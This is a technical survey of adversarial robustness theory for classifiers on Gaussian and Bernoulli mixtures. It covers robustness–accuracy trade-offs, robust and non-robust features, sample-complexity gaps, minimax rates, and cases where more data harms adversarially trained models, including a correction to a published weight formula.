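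The shape of the noise also matters. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) considered features that are each +y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The sum of 40,000 such features has a mean of 800y and a standard deviation of about 200, so its sign almost always matches y. An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000. Nakkiran proved that no linear classifier can have a robust error close to zero here, but rounding each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding recovers the original sum. Rounding doesn't help with Tsipras and colleagues' Gaussian features, because reversing a weak feature's mean gives it exactly the distribution it has in the other class.

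Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, describe Tsipras and colleagues' result as a conflict among linear classifiers, but its proof applies to all classifiers. Morris and colleagues' own theorem concerns arbitrary classifiers on continuous densities. If the Bayes boundary is smooth enough, the robust boundary stays within a constant times ε of it, or a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary has corners. This doesn't contradict the trade-off theorem, because the binary x₁ has no density. Also, an ε of 2η equals the ℓ∞ distance between the two classes' weak-feature means, so moving a boundary that far could change almost every prediction.

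### Robust and non-robust features

Tsipras and colleagues call x₁ a robust feature and the others non-robust. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines these terms formally. A feature is any function f from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. Its usefulness is its correlation with the label, E[y f(x)]. Its robust usefulness is the same average after the adversary has made y f(x) as small as possible for each input. The term "robust usefulness" comes from *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019). A useful, non-robust feature correlates positively with the label on clean inputs and negatively under attack.

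In the 10,000-feature example, x₁ has a usefulness of 0.90, and T, after scaling, has a usefulness of 0.95. An adversary with ε = 2η lowers these values to 0.84 and −0.95. A learner that considers only clean usefulness would favor T.

The definition of a useful, non-robust feature also covers mixtures of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one, an observation Ilyas and colleagues credit to Goh. For example, let a be a coordinate with mean y and standard deviation 1, and let b be pure noise with standard deviation 0.01. The feature a + 100b has a usefulness of 0.58, all of it due to a. A perturbation of 0.1, applied almost entirely to b, shifts the sum by about 10 and reverses the correlation. Ilyas and colleagues argue that their experiments with relabeled images rule out this explanation for the features they found.

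Some adversarial examples don't exploit useful features. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed some that don't transfer to other models and contain no patterns that another model could learn the classes from.

*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) concludes that, for models whose loss is linear in the features, the trade-off comes entirely from non-robust features and would disappear without them. Deleting the weak features from Tsipras and colleagues' model removes the trade-off, but only because no classifier can then exceed an accuracy of p.

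### When the data and the adversary measure distance differently

Ilyas and colleagues also analyzed an ordinary Gaussian mixture with an ℓ2 adversary, where the conflict comes from unequal noise. Their learner fits a mean μ and a covariance Σ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. It then predicts sign(xᵀΣ⁻¹μ). With unlimited clean data, it recovers the true mean and covariance, which gives the Bayes classifier.

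In the robust version, the adversary moves each example by up to ε to make it as improbable as possible under the learner's Gaussian for its class. The example's likelihood under that Gaussian depends on its Mahalanobis distance from the class mean, ‖x − μ‖_Σ⁻¹, which measures distance in units of noise. Because ε limits the Euclidean distance instead, a perturbation of a given size has the most effect on coordinates with little noise.

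Their first theorem measures the damage to a learner trained on clean data. It replaces the fixed budget with a price C on the size of the perturbation, and C must exceed 1/sᵢ² for every coordinate, where sᵢ is the standard deviation of the noise. The increase in loss is then proportional to

the sum over i of ( Csᵢ² / (Csᵢ² − 1) )² − 1

For a fixed total variance, this sum is smallest when every coordinate has the same variance. With C = 4 and two coordinates, it is 1.6 for variances of 1 and 1, 3.4 for 1.5 and 0.5, and 35 for 1.7 and 0.3. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that vulnerability arises "exactly as a misalignment" of the two metrics. That claim goes further than the formula, in which misalignment increases the damage but some damage remains even when the metrics agree.

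Their second theorem describes what robust training learns. To get a closed form, they let the adversary stretch the data's deviations from the class mean by a fixed factor in each coordinate, with an average squared perturbation of ε². They argue that this matches the original problem in high dimension. The learner still recovers the true mean, but for small enough budgets its covariance becomes

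Σ_r = ½Σ + κI + √(κΣ + ¼Σ²)

where κ is zero without an adversary and grows with ε. The learner is fitting a Gaussian to the stretched data. Each fitted standard deviation is rᵢ = sᵢ/2 + √(sᵢ²/4 + κ), and the squares of the increases rᵢ − sᵢ add up to ε². Quiet coordinates stretch the most, so the fitted noise becomes more even across coordinates and the classifier relies less on the quiet ones.

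The best robust classifier against an ℓ2 adversary has weights (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, in Kumano's form. Both formulas add artificial noise, but in different amounts. The next table covers the earlier mixture, with μ = (1, 0.2), noise of 1 and 0.1, and ε = 0.2, and the same mixture with the means doubled to (2, 0.4). The weight ratio is the second weight divided by the first.

| Classifier | Weight ratio | Robust error | Weight ratio, means doubled | Robust error, means doubled |
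|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20 | 32.8% | 20 | 0.37% |
| Robust maximum likelihood | 2.6 | 17.6% | 2.6 | 0.82% |
| Best robust | 2.1 | 17.5% | 10 | 0.24% |

Robust maximum likelihood is almost optimal with the original means, but when the means are doubled it does worse under attack than the standard classifier, because Σ_r doesn't depend on μ. When the classes are further apart, the same budget does less harm, and the best robust classifier can rely more on the quiet coordinate. The adversary in the likelihood problem pushes each point away from its own class mean, even when that takes it further from the decision boundary, so the fitted covariance doesn't reflect how much harm the budget can do. Ilyas and colleagues interpret robust training as enforcing a prior over features, with a strength set by ε, and a prior can help or hurt depending on how well it suits the problem.

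Their third theorem concerns the angle between μ and w, the direction in which a linear classifier is most sensitive. Robust training reduces the largest angle that any μ can produce, from 79° to 59° at the noise levels in the table. They offer this as an explanation for why the input gradients of robust image classifiers look more meaningful to people, but the theorem compares only worst cases, and the angle for a particular μ can behave differently.

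### Comparing the two mechanisms

In Tsipras and colleagues' model, the conflict between robustness and accuracy depends on high dimension and an ℓ∞ budget. The attack changes each of 10,000 weak features by 0.06, for a total Euclidean length of 6, which equals the distance between the two classes' means on those features. In Ilyas and colleagues' model, the conflict needs only two coordinates and an ℓ2 budget much smaller than the distance between the class means. A non-robust feature in this model can be strongly predictive by itself, as long as its signal and noise are both small in the units that limit the adversary.

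The conflict that Tsipras and colleagues describe requires one feature stronger than the rest, but that feature can be Gaussian. Without x₁, the weak features form an isotropic mixture with equal means, and one classifier minimizes both standard and robust error until the adversary is strong enough to cancel the means. Suppose x₁ is Gaussian with mean 1.645y and standard deviation 1, so that its sign matches the label 95% of the time. In the 10,000-feature example with ε = 0.06, the standard Bayes classifier then has a standard accuracy of 99.97% and a robust accuracy of 3.1%. The robust Bayes classifier uses x₁ alone and has a standard accuracy of 95.0% and a robust accuracy of 94.4%. A binary x₁ makes the proof simpler because both of its values have the same odds of matching the label, p to 1 − p, and those odds become the factor in the theorem.

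Unlimited data doesn't remove either conflict. For the ℓ2 case, Kumano proved that linear-attention transformers given standard training on a family of Gaussian tasks exceed the best robust error by a fixed amount, even with infinitely many tasks and examples. This gap disappears only when the adversary has no budget or μ is an eigenvector of Σ.

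## Why robust learning can need more examples

Limited data is a separate problem from the conflict between robustness and accuracy. A few examples can be enough to learn an accurate classifier but too few to learn a robust one, even when a classifier with almost no robust error exists. Schmidt and colleagues proved this for an isotropic mixture in which ‖μ‖₂ = √d, so a typical entry of μ has magnitude about 1, and the noise σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4).

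Their learner averages the vectors yᵢxᵢ and uses the result as its weights. With a single example, its standard classification error is at most 1% with high probability. Against an ℓ∞ adversary with budget ε, one example is still enough for 1% robust error if ε ≤ d^(−1/4)/4. For larger budgets, up to ε = 1/4, the learner needs on the order of ε²√d examples.

The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, even one with unlimited computing power. If σ is of order d^(1/4), μ is random and n is below order ε²√d / log d, the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is at best slightly better than random guessing. For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore needs about √d times as many examples as standard learning, up to a logarithmic factor.

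### Why an average of a few examples is fragile

The average of n vectors yᵢxᵢ is w = μ + (σ/√n)g, where g has independent standard normal entries. Its robust accuracy is Φ((w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂)), so the noise in w affects robust accuracy through w·μ, ‖w‖₁ and ‖w‖₂.

Let d = 10,000, let every entry of μ be +1 or −1, and let σ = 5 and ε = 0.25. A single coordinate has the right sign only 58% of the time, but the best classifier combines all 10,000, and its score is on average 20 standard deviations from zero on clean inputs and 15 under attack. The lowest possible clean and robust errors are therefore both practically zero.

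With one example, each weight is +1 or −1 plus noise of standard deviation 5. The product w·μ is still about 10,000, as it would be if w equaled μ, because the noise in different coordinates has random signs and mostly cancels. But the noise increases the length of w from 100 to about 510, so the average score is 3.9 standard deviations above zero, which gives a standard error of about 0.004%.

The terms of ‖w‖₁ are absolute values, so they cannot cancel. The average absolute weight is 4.07, compared with 1 for μ. The adversary can therefore lower the score by 0.25 × 40,700, or about 10,170, which is slightly more than the whole signal.

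| Training examples | w·μ | Loss to the attack, ε‖w‖₁ | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,170 | 0.004% | 53% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 7,330 | Below 0.001% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 5,380 | Below 0.001% | 0.03% |
| μ known exactly | 10,000 | 2,500 | Below 0.001% | Below 0.001% |

These are typical values. With one example, the robust error varies from about 45% to 60% depending on the draw.

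When noise dominates the weights, the average absolute weight is about 0.8σ/√n, and the attack cancels the signal when n is about 0.64ε²σ², which is almost exactly one in this example. This value of n depends on the dimension d through σ. The noise in a training example and the noise in a test example have a dot product of about σ²√d, while the signal is d, so one example gives an accurate classifier only if σ² is small compared with √d. Schmidt and colleagues let σ² grow in proportion to √d, so ε²σ² grows in proportion to ε²√d.

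The constants in their theorem are loose. The proof replaces ‖w‖₁ with its largest possible value, √d‖w‖₂, and guarantees a robust error of 1% from 64ε²√d examples when σ ≤ d^(1/4)/32. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.25, this guarantee requires 400 examples at a noise level of σ = 0.31, where one example would be enough.

Schmidt and colleagues left other norms for later work, but the formula gives a similar result for an ℓ2 adversary. If the Euclidean budget is 25, the length of the ℓ∞ attack above, the robust error is 86% with one example and 0.8% with four.

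The gap can also occur when accuracy takes more than one example. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) chose σ so that n₀ examples give a standard error of at most 1/3, for any n₀ much smaller than d. Then 4ε²√(d/n₀) times as many examples are enough for a robust error of 0.1%. This multiple grows with the dimension d and shrinks as the standard task needs more examples.

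### Why no algorithm can avoid the problem

Plain averaging might be a bad method, so Schmidt and colleagues prove a lower bound on the robust error of every method. They draw μ at random, with standard normal entries, and bound the robust error averaged over this draw. An algorithm with a high average error must have a high error for at least some values of μ.

After n examples, everything the learner can know about μ is in its posterior distribution, the distribution of μ given the training data. This is again Gaussian. Its mean is

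m = n/(σ² + n) × (the average of yᵢxᵢ)

and each entry of μ has a remaining variance of σ²/(σ² + n). A fresh positive example is μ plus noise, so given the training data it comes from a Gaussian cloud centered at m. A fresh negative example comes from a cloud of the same shape centered at −m.

Suppose every entry of m is at most ε in absolute value. The adversary can then subtract m from every positive example and add it to every negative one. This centers both clouds at the origin and makes them identical. Any classifier's error rates on the two classes then add up to 1, so its average error is 1/2.

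The lower bound on robust error for a known distribution used the same kind of shift, but the adversary had to cancel μ itself, whose entries are about 1. Here the adversary only has to cancel the learner's best guess at μ, whose entries are close to zero when there are few examples.

Each entry of m has a standard deviation of √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of d such entries is roughly √(2 log d) times that. The adversary has to cancel even the largest entry, so it can cancel m when n is below about ε²σ²/(2 log d). Schmidt and colleagues prove the bound with an 8 in place of the 2.

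The bound is useful only in very high dimensions. With d = 100 million, σ = 50 and ε = 0.25, one example is enough to reach a standard (non-robust) classification error of about 0.003%. The exact form of the bound implies that with four examples, every algorithm has an expected robust error of at least 48%. Plain averaging needs about 100 examples to bring its robust error below 50%.

In the 10,000-coordinate example the bound is uninformative. The entries of m have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so a fifth of them exceed the adversary's budget of 0.25 in magnitude. A learner can use this by soft-thresholding m. The best threshold, measured on the scale of the single training example, is about 6.5, which sets 80% of the entries to zero and gives a robust error of about 15%. Most of the 53% error was therefore due to the method rather than the sample size.

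The perturbation in the proof depends only on the training data and the label. It is the same for every test input in a class, and it works against every model trained on those data, whatever the algorithm. Schmidt and colleagues connect this to the transfer of adversarial examples between networks. But the proof explains transfer only between models that share a training set, because m cancels the information about μ in that set. It doesn't cover the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues found between networks trained on different images.

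Every input in a class gets the same perturbation, so moving the two class means by up to ε in each coordinate would have an identical effect. The lower bound therefore applies to a worst-case change in the data distribution as well as to an attacker who edits individual inputs.

Schmidt and colleagues point out two cases where the bound may not apply. Real data may have less noise than the theorem assumes, or the learner may have prior information about μ, which the theorem excludes by drawing μ at random. A network's architecture could provide such information. They suggest that building more prior knowledge into models could make up for some of the missing data.

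Unlabeled examples can also close the gap in this model. Carmon and colleagues and, independently, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) proved that a learner with just enough labels for standard accuracy can become robust by guessing the labels of further examples and using those guesses to average the examples. This learner needs only a constant factor more inputs than one given every label. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) use order d unlabeled examples to find the line through the two class means and one labeled example to decide which end is positive.

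### When rounding removes the gap

Schmidt and colleagues' second model has the same standard sample complexity as the first, but a very different robust sample complexity. In this Bernoulli model, each entry of μ is +1 or −1, and each coordinate xᵢ equals yμᵢ with probability 1/2 + τ and −yμᵢ otherwise. When τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), one example is again enough for a standard error of at most 1%.

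As in the Gaussian model, learning a linear classifier here takes more examples if it must be robust. For budgets ε close to τ, any algorithm that outputs a linear classifier needs at least order √d / log d examples to do much better than chance under attack. For ε above 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, even with unlimited data.

As in Nakkiran's example, rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes the attack. One training example is then enough for a robust error of at most 1% for every ε below 1.

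With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, for example, each coordinate matches its class 60% of the time. A linear classifier that uses one training example as its weights has an average score of 400 on clean inputs, with a standard deviation of 98, so it misclassifies about 0.002% of them. An attack with ε = 0.05 lowers every score by 500 and raises the error to about 85%. Using the average of three examples as the weights reduces the error under this attack to 0.9%. Rounding the inputs reduces it to 0.002% with only one example, and ε could be almost 20 times as large without changing that error.

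Rounding doesn't protect Gaussian coordinates in this way, because a shifted value looks like an ordinary one. Schmidt and colleagues chose the Bernoulli model to resemble MNIST, whose pixels are mostly close to black or white. They found that a thresholding layer reduced the data needed for robustness on MNIST.

In *It Is All About Data*, a survey of 77 papers, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) report that robust learning needs more examples for Gaussian mixtures than for Bernoulli mixtures. This is correct if the learner may use any classifier. If the classifier must be linear, both models require on the order of √d examples, up to logarithmic factors, and the Bernoulli learner is protected only against much smaller perturbations than the Gaussian learner.

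The Gaussian lower bound extends to some non-Gaussian data. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) draw a point from a Gaussian mixture and pass it through a nonlinear function, much as an image generator turns random numbers into a picture. They prove the same lower bound, of order ε²√d / log d, on the number of examples that any algorithm needs. Their function must be Lipschitz, meaning it can't magnify a change in its input by more than a fixed factor. The result would fail without this condition. The sign function violates it, because an arbitrarily small change in the input can make the output jump from −1 to +1. Taking the sign of every coordinate turns a Gaussian mixture with mean entries of ±1 into the Bernoulli model, where the bound doesn't hold.

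### How fast a learner approaches the best robust error

Schmidt and colleagues measure how many examples a learner needs to reach a fixed error. A different question is how quickly the learner's robust error approaches the lowest possible one as n grows. In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar answer it for any covariance matrix and any norm. The excess robust error, meaning the amount by which a classifier exceeds the optimum, is of order

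exp(−r²/8) · d/n

where r is the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio. This is a minimax rate. For every learning algorithm, some mixture with ratio r has an excess error at least this large, apart from lower-order terms in the exponent, and one efficient algorithm achieves the rate up to a factor of r.

That algorithm is a plug-in estimator. It estimates μ and Σ from the training data, solves the convex program for the adversary's best shift as if the estimates were exact, and computes the weights Σ⁻¹(μ − z*) from the results. It doesn't require the value of r.

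The rate has two factors, exp(−r²/8) and d/n. The first is proportional to the density of attacked scores at the decision boundary, which is r/2 standard deviations from their mean. This density determines how many predictions change when the boundary moves slightly. The second factor comes from the estimates of μ and Σ, which have errors of order √(d/n). Because the ideal weights maximize robust accuracy, a small error in them lowers that accuracy in proportion to the square of the error, which is of order d/n.

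Standard learning has the same rate, with the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio in place of r. The adversary leaves d/n unchanged and slows learning only by reducing the ratio. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) restates the result in terms of the lowest achievable error. In both problems, the excess error is roughly that error multiplied by d/n. Getting within 10% of the lowest achievable error therefore takes a number of examples proportional to d, with or without an adversary.

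This doesn't contradict the √d gap, because the d/n rate applies when there are many more examples than coordinates, while the gap appears when n is far smaller than d. In the 10,000-coordinate case, one training example gives a standard error of 0.004%. That meets Schmidt and colleagues' criterion for success, but it is still far above the best possible standard error, Φ(−20).

The plug-in estimator is not designed for that early stage, when there are fewer examples than coordinates and its estimate of Σ can't be inverted. Even if the learner knows Σ, soft-thresholding the single example by ε = 0.25 lowers the robust error only from 53% to 49%. The learner needs the much larger threshold of 6.5 because its estimate of μ is mostly noise.

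With plenty of data, the plug-in estimator clearly outperforms plain averaging. As n grows, the average of yᵢxᵢ approaches μ, which for isotropic noise gives the standard Bayes classifier. If that classifier differs from the optimal robust one, the robust error of plain averaging converges to a value above the optimum. Dan and colleagues simulated a mixture with 50 coordinates, unit noise and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, in which the adversary could cancel every coordinate except the first. The next table gives the limiting robust errors for the three values they used for the first coordinate's mean, calculated from the formula for robust error.

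| Mean of first coordinate | Mean of the other 49 | Limit of plain averaging | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 19.9% | 15.9% |
| 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.9% | 2.3% |

In their simulations, with up to 12,800 examples, the error of plain averaging leveled off above the optimum, while the plug-in estimator kept improving. This doesn't affect Schmidt and colleagues' theorem, because its classes are so far apart that plain averaging still gets below 1% error.

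### When the cost is constant, polynomial or exponential

Dan and colleagues also compare the robust and standard rates for the same mixture. With isotropic noise of standard deviation 1 and an ℓ2 adversary, the robust excess error is larger by a factor of about

exp( ε‖μ‖₂ − ε²/2 )

The product ε‖μ‖₂ therefore largely determines how much robustness slows learning. If the product is at most a constant, the slowdown is at most a constant factor. If it is of order log d, the factor can be a power of d, and if it is of order d, the factor can be exponential in d. The last case requires ‖μ‖₂ to be at least of order √d, since an adversary whose budget ε exceeded ‖μ‖₂ would make the classes identical.

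For example, with ‖μ‖₂ = 4, the factor is 2.6 at ε = 0.25, 33 at ε = 1 and about 400 at ε = 2. With ‖μ‖₂ = 10 and ε = 1, it is about 13,000.

A large factor doesn't always matter in practice. In the last case, the standard excess error is around 10⁻²² times d/n and the robust one around 10⁻¹⁸ times d/n, and no test could detect either. The factor grows with the distance between the classes, but so does the accuracy of both classifiers. The increase in excess error is easiest to notice when the adversary removes most of a moderate separation. With ‖μ‖₂ = 4 and ε = 2, the lowest achievable error rises from 0.003% to 2.3%, and the excess error rises with it.

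Other minimax results use different benchmarks. According to *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Dohmatob (2024) compared linear classifiers under worst-case attack with the best robust linear classifier, rather than the best classifier of any kind, and obtained bounds optimal up to logarithmic factors.

### Worst-case distributions and separated data

The Gaussian gap disappears when each kind of learning is judged on its own hardest distribution. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, sample complexity is the number of examples that is enough for every distribution. It depends on the VC dimension of the permitted classifiers, which is the largest number of points they can label in every possible way. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that robust learning has the same worst-case sample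 complexity as standard learning, up to constant factors, for every type of perturbation. Their algorithm trains robust classifiers on random subsets of the data and combines their votes, so the final classifier may not belong to the original class.

Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of about d, so standard learning needs on the order of d examples in the worst case. The mixture that Schmidt and colleagues studied is much easier, and one example is enough for standard learning. Robust learning on it takes more, on the order of ε²√d examples, but this is still far below d. A sample gap of this kind can appear only where standard learning needs fewer examples than in the worst case.

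Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger gap on another easy family of distributions. In the Gaussian results, robust learning needs more examples partly because the lowest robust error is higher than the lowest standard error. They therefore studied distributions in which both are zero, meaning that some linear classifier labels every input correctly under every allowed perturbation. Gaussian mixtures only approximate this, because as the classes move apart, both errors approach zero but the ratio of robust to standard error grows without limit.

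They also require the margin, the Euclidean distance from the best boundary to the nearest data point, to be at least a fixed fraction of the data's diameter. A max-margin classifier, which keeps its boundary as far as possible from the training examples, then has an expected standard error of order 1/n in any dimension. They prove that every algorithm has an expected robust error of at least order d/n on some distribution in the family. The ratio between the two is of order d, compared with √d in the Gaussian model. The result holds for every ℓp adversary with p > 1, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

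In the hard distributions, the adversary's budget is so large that only one linear boundary is perfectly robust, and turning it slightly in any direction exposes some inputs to attack. To find this boundary, the learner has to see examples near the edges of both classes, and the number it needs grows with d. For standard accuracy, the learner can also use any of the many other boundaries that separate the clean data perfectly.

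If the classes are further apart than the adversary's budget requires, the learner needs far fewer examples. Let γ be the margin that remains after the adversary has moved every point as far as it can, and let Δ be the diameter of the data after those moves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an algorithm whose expected robust error is of order Δ²/(γ²n) with n training examples. The algorithm is a perceptron trained on perturbed examples. It goes through the training examples in order and perturbs each one in the worst way for the current weights. If the classifier gets the perturbed example wrong, the algorithm adds that example times its label y to the weights.

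Their bound contains no explicit d, and they describe it as independent of dimension. For an ℓ∞ adversary, however, it can still depend on d through the diameter Δ. Moving every coordinate by up to ε in either direction makes Δ at least 2ε√d, so the bound is at least of order ε²d/(γ²n). It stays constant as d grows only if the remaining margin γ grows like √d.

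## When additional training data makes an adversarially trained classifier worse

More data brings a good robust learner closer to the best robust classifier. That classifier may ignore features that help on clean inputs, so more data can make clean performance worse. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) studied this effect in a Gaussian mixture in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) compared robust models with standard ones. Both papers measure test loss on clean inputs rather than robust error.

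### Keeping or dropping a coordinate

Both papers use the linear loss −y(w·x). This loss has no minimum because larger weights can always lower it, so both papers cap each weight's absolute value at W. The noise is independent across coordinates, and the adversary can perturb x by at most ε in ℓ∞ norm.

Let u be the average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ. The average attacked loss is then −(w·u − ε‖w‖₁), which splits into a separate problem for each coordinate j:

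maximize uⱼwⱼ − ε|wⱼ| subject to |wⱼ| ≤ W

The net gain from each unit of weight on coordinate j is at most |uⱼ| − ε. The coordinate therefore gets the full weight W, with the sign of uⱼ, if |uⱼ| is larger than ε, and zero weight if it is smaller.

For one coordinate with mean 1, unit noise, ε = 1.2 and W = 1, the adversary can more than cancel the mean, so the ideal robust weight is zero. With a single training example, however, the estimate u has a standard deviation of 1, so it exceeds 1.2 in 42% of cases and falls below −1.2 in 1.4%, and the average weight is 0.41. With 100 examples, the standard deviation is 0.1 and u exceeds 1.2 in only 2.3% of cases.

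| Training examples | Average weight | Clean test loss | Robust test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | −0.41 | 0.115 |
| 10 | 0.26 | −0.26 | 0.053 |
| 25 | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.005 |

Lower is better in both loss columns. Classifiers trained on small samples did well on clean inputs because they kept a useful coordinate by mistake. If the perturbation budget is the same in testing and training, the expected robust loss falls as n grows, for any mean and any ε.

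Classification error can follow the same pattern. With 100 such coordinates, one training example gives a clean error of almost zero and a robust error of about 95%. With 100 examples, the learner keeps two or three coordinates on average, and sometimes none. If a classifier with no weights is treated as guessing at random, the clean error is then about 12% and the robust error about 61%. With enough data, both errors approach 50%, the lowest robust error possible here.

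### Three regimes, and a mistake in one of them

Min and colleagues divide adversaries into three regimes:

- A weak adversary has a budget well below every coordinate's mean. Clean loss falls with each extra example.
- A medium adversary has a budget just below the means. Clean loss falls, then rises, then falls again, a pattern called double descent. As ε approaches the mean, the rising stage becomes arbitrarily long.
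- A strong adversary has a budget at least as large as every mean. Clean loss rises with n, except perhaps at the very start.

The proof for the medium regime relies on an incorrect formula for the trained weights. Both 2020 papers give the weights as W·sign(u − ε·sign(u)). When |uⱼ| is below ε, this formula gives the weight the opposite sign to uⱼ, but the correct weight is zero. The opposite-sign weight contributes −W(|uⱼ| + ε) to the objective being maximized, while a zero weight contributes 0, so the formula can't be the solution. The error comes from a lemma by Chen and colleagues whose proof considers only nonzero weights.

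The correction matters most when ε is slightly below the mean. The average weights below are for one coordinate with mean 1, noise standard deviation 2 and ε = 0.9. The clean loss is the negative of the weight.

| Training examples | Standard training | Adversarial training | Published formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
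| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The double descent appears only in the last column. With the correct weights, clean loss falls as n grows whenever ε is at most the mean, so the weak and medium regimes merge.

The strong regime survives for any ε above the mean. For a single coordinate, clean loss starts to rise when n passes

σ²/(2εμ) · ln( (ε + μ)/(ε − μ) )

This is almost exactly 1 in the first example, so the decline there began immediately. With twice the noise, it would begin at n = 4.

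Double descent can still occur when some coordinates have means above ε and others have means below it, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Suppose ε is 1, the noise has standard deviation 2, one coordinate has mean 1.1 and five have mean 0.5. The clean loss is −0.85 with one training example and improves to −1.18 with four, as the learner gets more of the signs right. It worsens to −0.78 with 64 examples, because the learner has nearly always dropped the five weak coordinates. It improves again to −0.93 with 400 examples, as the estimate of the strong coordinate settles above ε.

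### The gap between robust and standard models

Chen and colleagues prove that, under the linear loss, the adversarially trained model's clean loss is never lower than the standard model's. When ε exceeds every mean, the gap between the two losses grows with every extra example. When ε is below every mean, the gap first grows and eventually shrinks to zero. In the table above, it is 0.03 with one example, peaks at about 0.39 near 25 examples and is back to 0.06 at 1,000.

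A growing gap doesn't mean that the robust model is getting worse. Between 1 and 25 examples, the adversarially trained model's clean loss improves, but the standard model's improves faster. The standard learner only needs the correct sign for u, while the robust learner also needs u to exceed ε. The growing stage lasts for a number of examples of order

(σ/μ)² · ln( 1/(1 − ε/μ) )

plus a constant multiple of (σ/μ)². The shrinking stage can take much longer, because the learner must reliably distinguish μ from ε, which requires n to be large compared with σ²/(μ − ε)². In the example this quantity is 400.

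The incorrect formula has little effect on these results. It doubles the gap for every n, so the stages occur at the same sample sizes. The correct limiting gap for a strong adversary is Wμ per coordinate, not 2Wμ.

Chen and colleagues find the same two regimes in a Bernoulli model like the one Schmidt and colleagues use. The gap oscillates in this model because an average of n two-valued numbers can take only a few values, but the curve through the middle of the oscillations rises and falls as it does in the Gaussian case.

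### How far the effect depends on the loss

The linear loss is unusual in practice. It keeps falling as the score grows on examples that are already correct, so the weights need an artificial cap. Capping each weight separately also causes the keep-or-drop rule. If the cap limited the Euclidean length of w instead, minimizing the same loss would soft-threshold u, just as the best robust classifier soft-thresholds μ. With a cap on each weight, even a standard learner with unlimited data gives a coordinate with mean 0.01 the same weight as one with mean 1. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi point out that the linear loss is convenient because it has a closed-form solution, but that accuracy can behave very differently under nonlinear losses, such as the logistic and hinge losses for which they derive exact predictions.

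Min and colleagues also prove a result for classification error, in a toy problem they call the Manhattan model. There are N locations along a line, each with a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ. The classifier is a boundary whose height can vary by location and stays at zero where there is no training data. If ε is between 2μ and 1/2, a positive training example makes the learner lower the boundary at that location to μ − ε. This protects the positive point but puts the negative point on the wrong side. With 10 locations, the expected clean error rises from 5% after one example to about 33% after ten, while the robust error, which training targets, falls from 95% to about 67%.

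Their simulations include a Gaussian mixture on a line with μ = σ = 1, where the learner chooses a threshold that minimizes robust training error. Clean error falls with n (after the first three examples) for ε up to 0.5, rises and then falls for ε between 0.7 and 1, and keeps rising for larger ε. These results don't depend on the faulty formula, so a medium regime does exist for this learner. Against a strong adversary, the best robust threshold is infinitely far out, because predicting a single class gives 50% robust error and any finite threshold does worse. With more data, the most extreme points lie farther out, and the learner can place the threshold beyond them.

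They also adversarially trained a support vector machine on a two-dimensional mixture with means ±(1, 1) and unit noise. At ε = 0.7, below the signal in each coordinate, its hinge loss on clean data rose as the training set grew. This doesn't show that its accuracy fell, because the hinge loss also depends on the length of the weight vector, which adversarial training shortens. By symmetry, training with unlimited data at this ε gives equal positive weights, which is the best direction for clean accuracy.

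Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, criticizes both papers on similar grounds. In one dimension, any positive weight, however small, gives the best possible clean accuracy. Hayes trained a one-dimensional classifier by gradient descent on the linear loss, without capping the weight. When ε exceeds μ, the weight stays near zero. It falls slowly from positive values and rises quickly from negative ones, so it is positive more often than not. With μ = σ = 1, Hayes reports test accuracy of 84.12% at ε = 0 and 84.06% at ε = 20.

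The second figure makes training look more reliable than it is. The average step can be zero only if the weight is positive a fraction (1 + μ/ε)/2 of the time, which is 52.5% at ε = 20, so stopping at a random step would give the wrong sign nearly half the time. Hayes also argues that any positive weights are optimal in higher dimensions, which is not generally true. With two equally informative coordinates of mean 1 and unit noise, weights of (10, 1) give 86% accuracy and equal weights give 92%. But the warning about applying these results to real data is reasonable, since nonlinear classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 didn't tolerate huge training budgets in this way.

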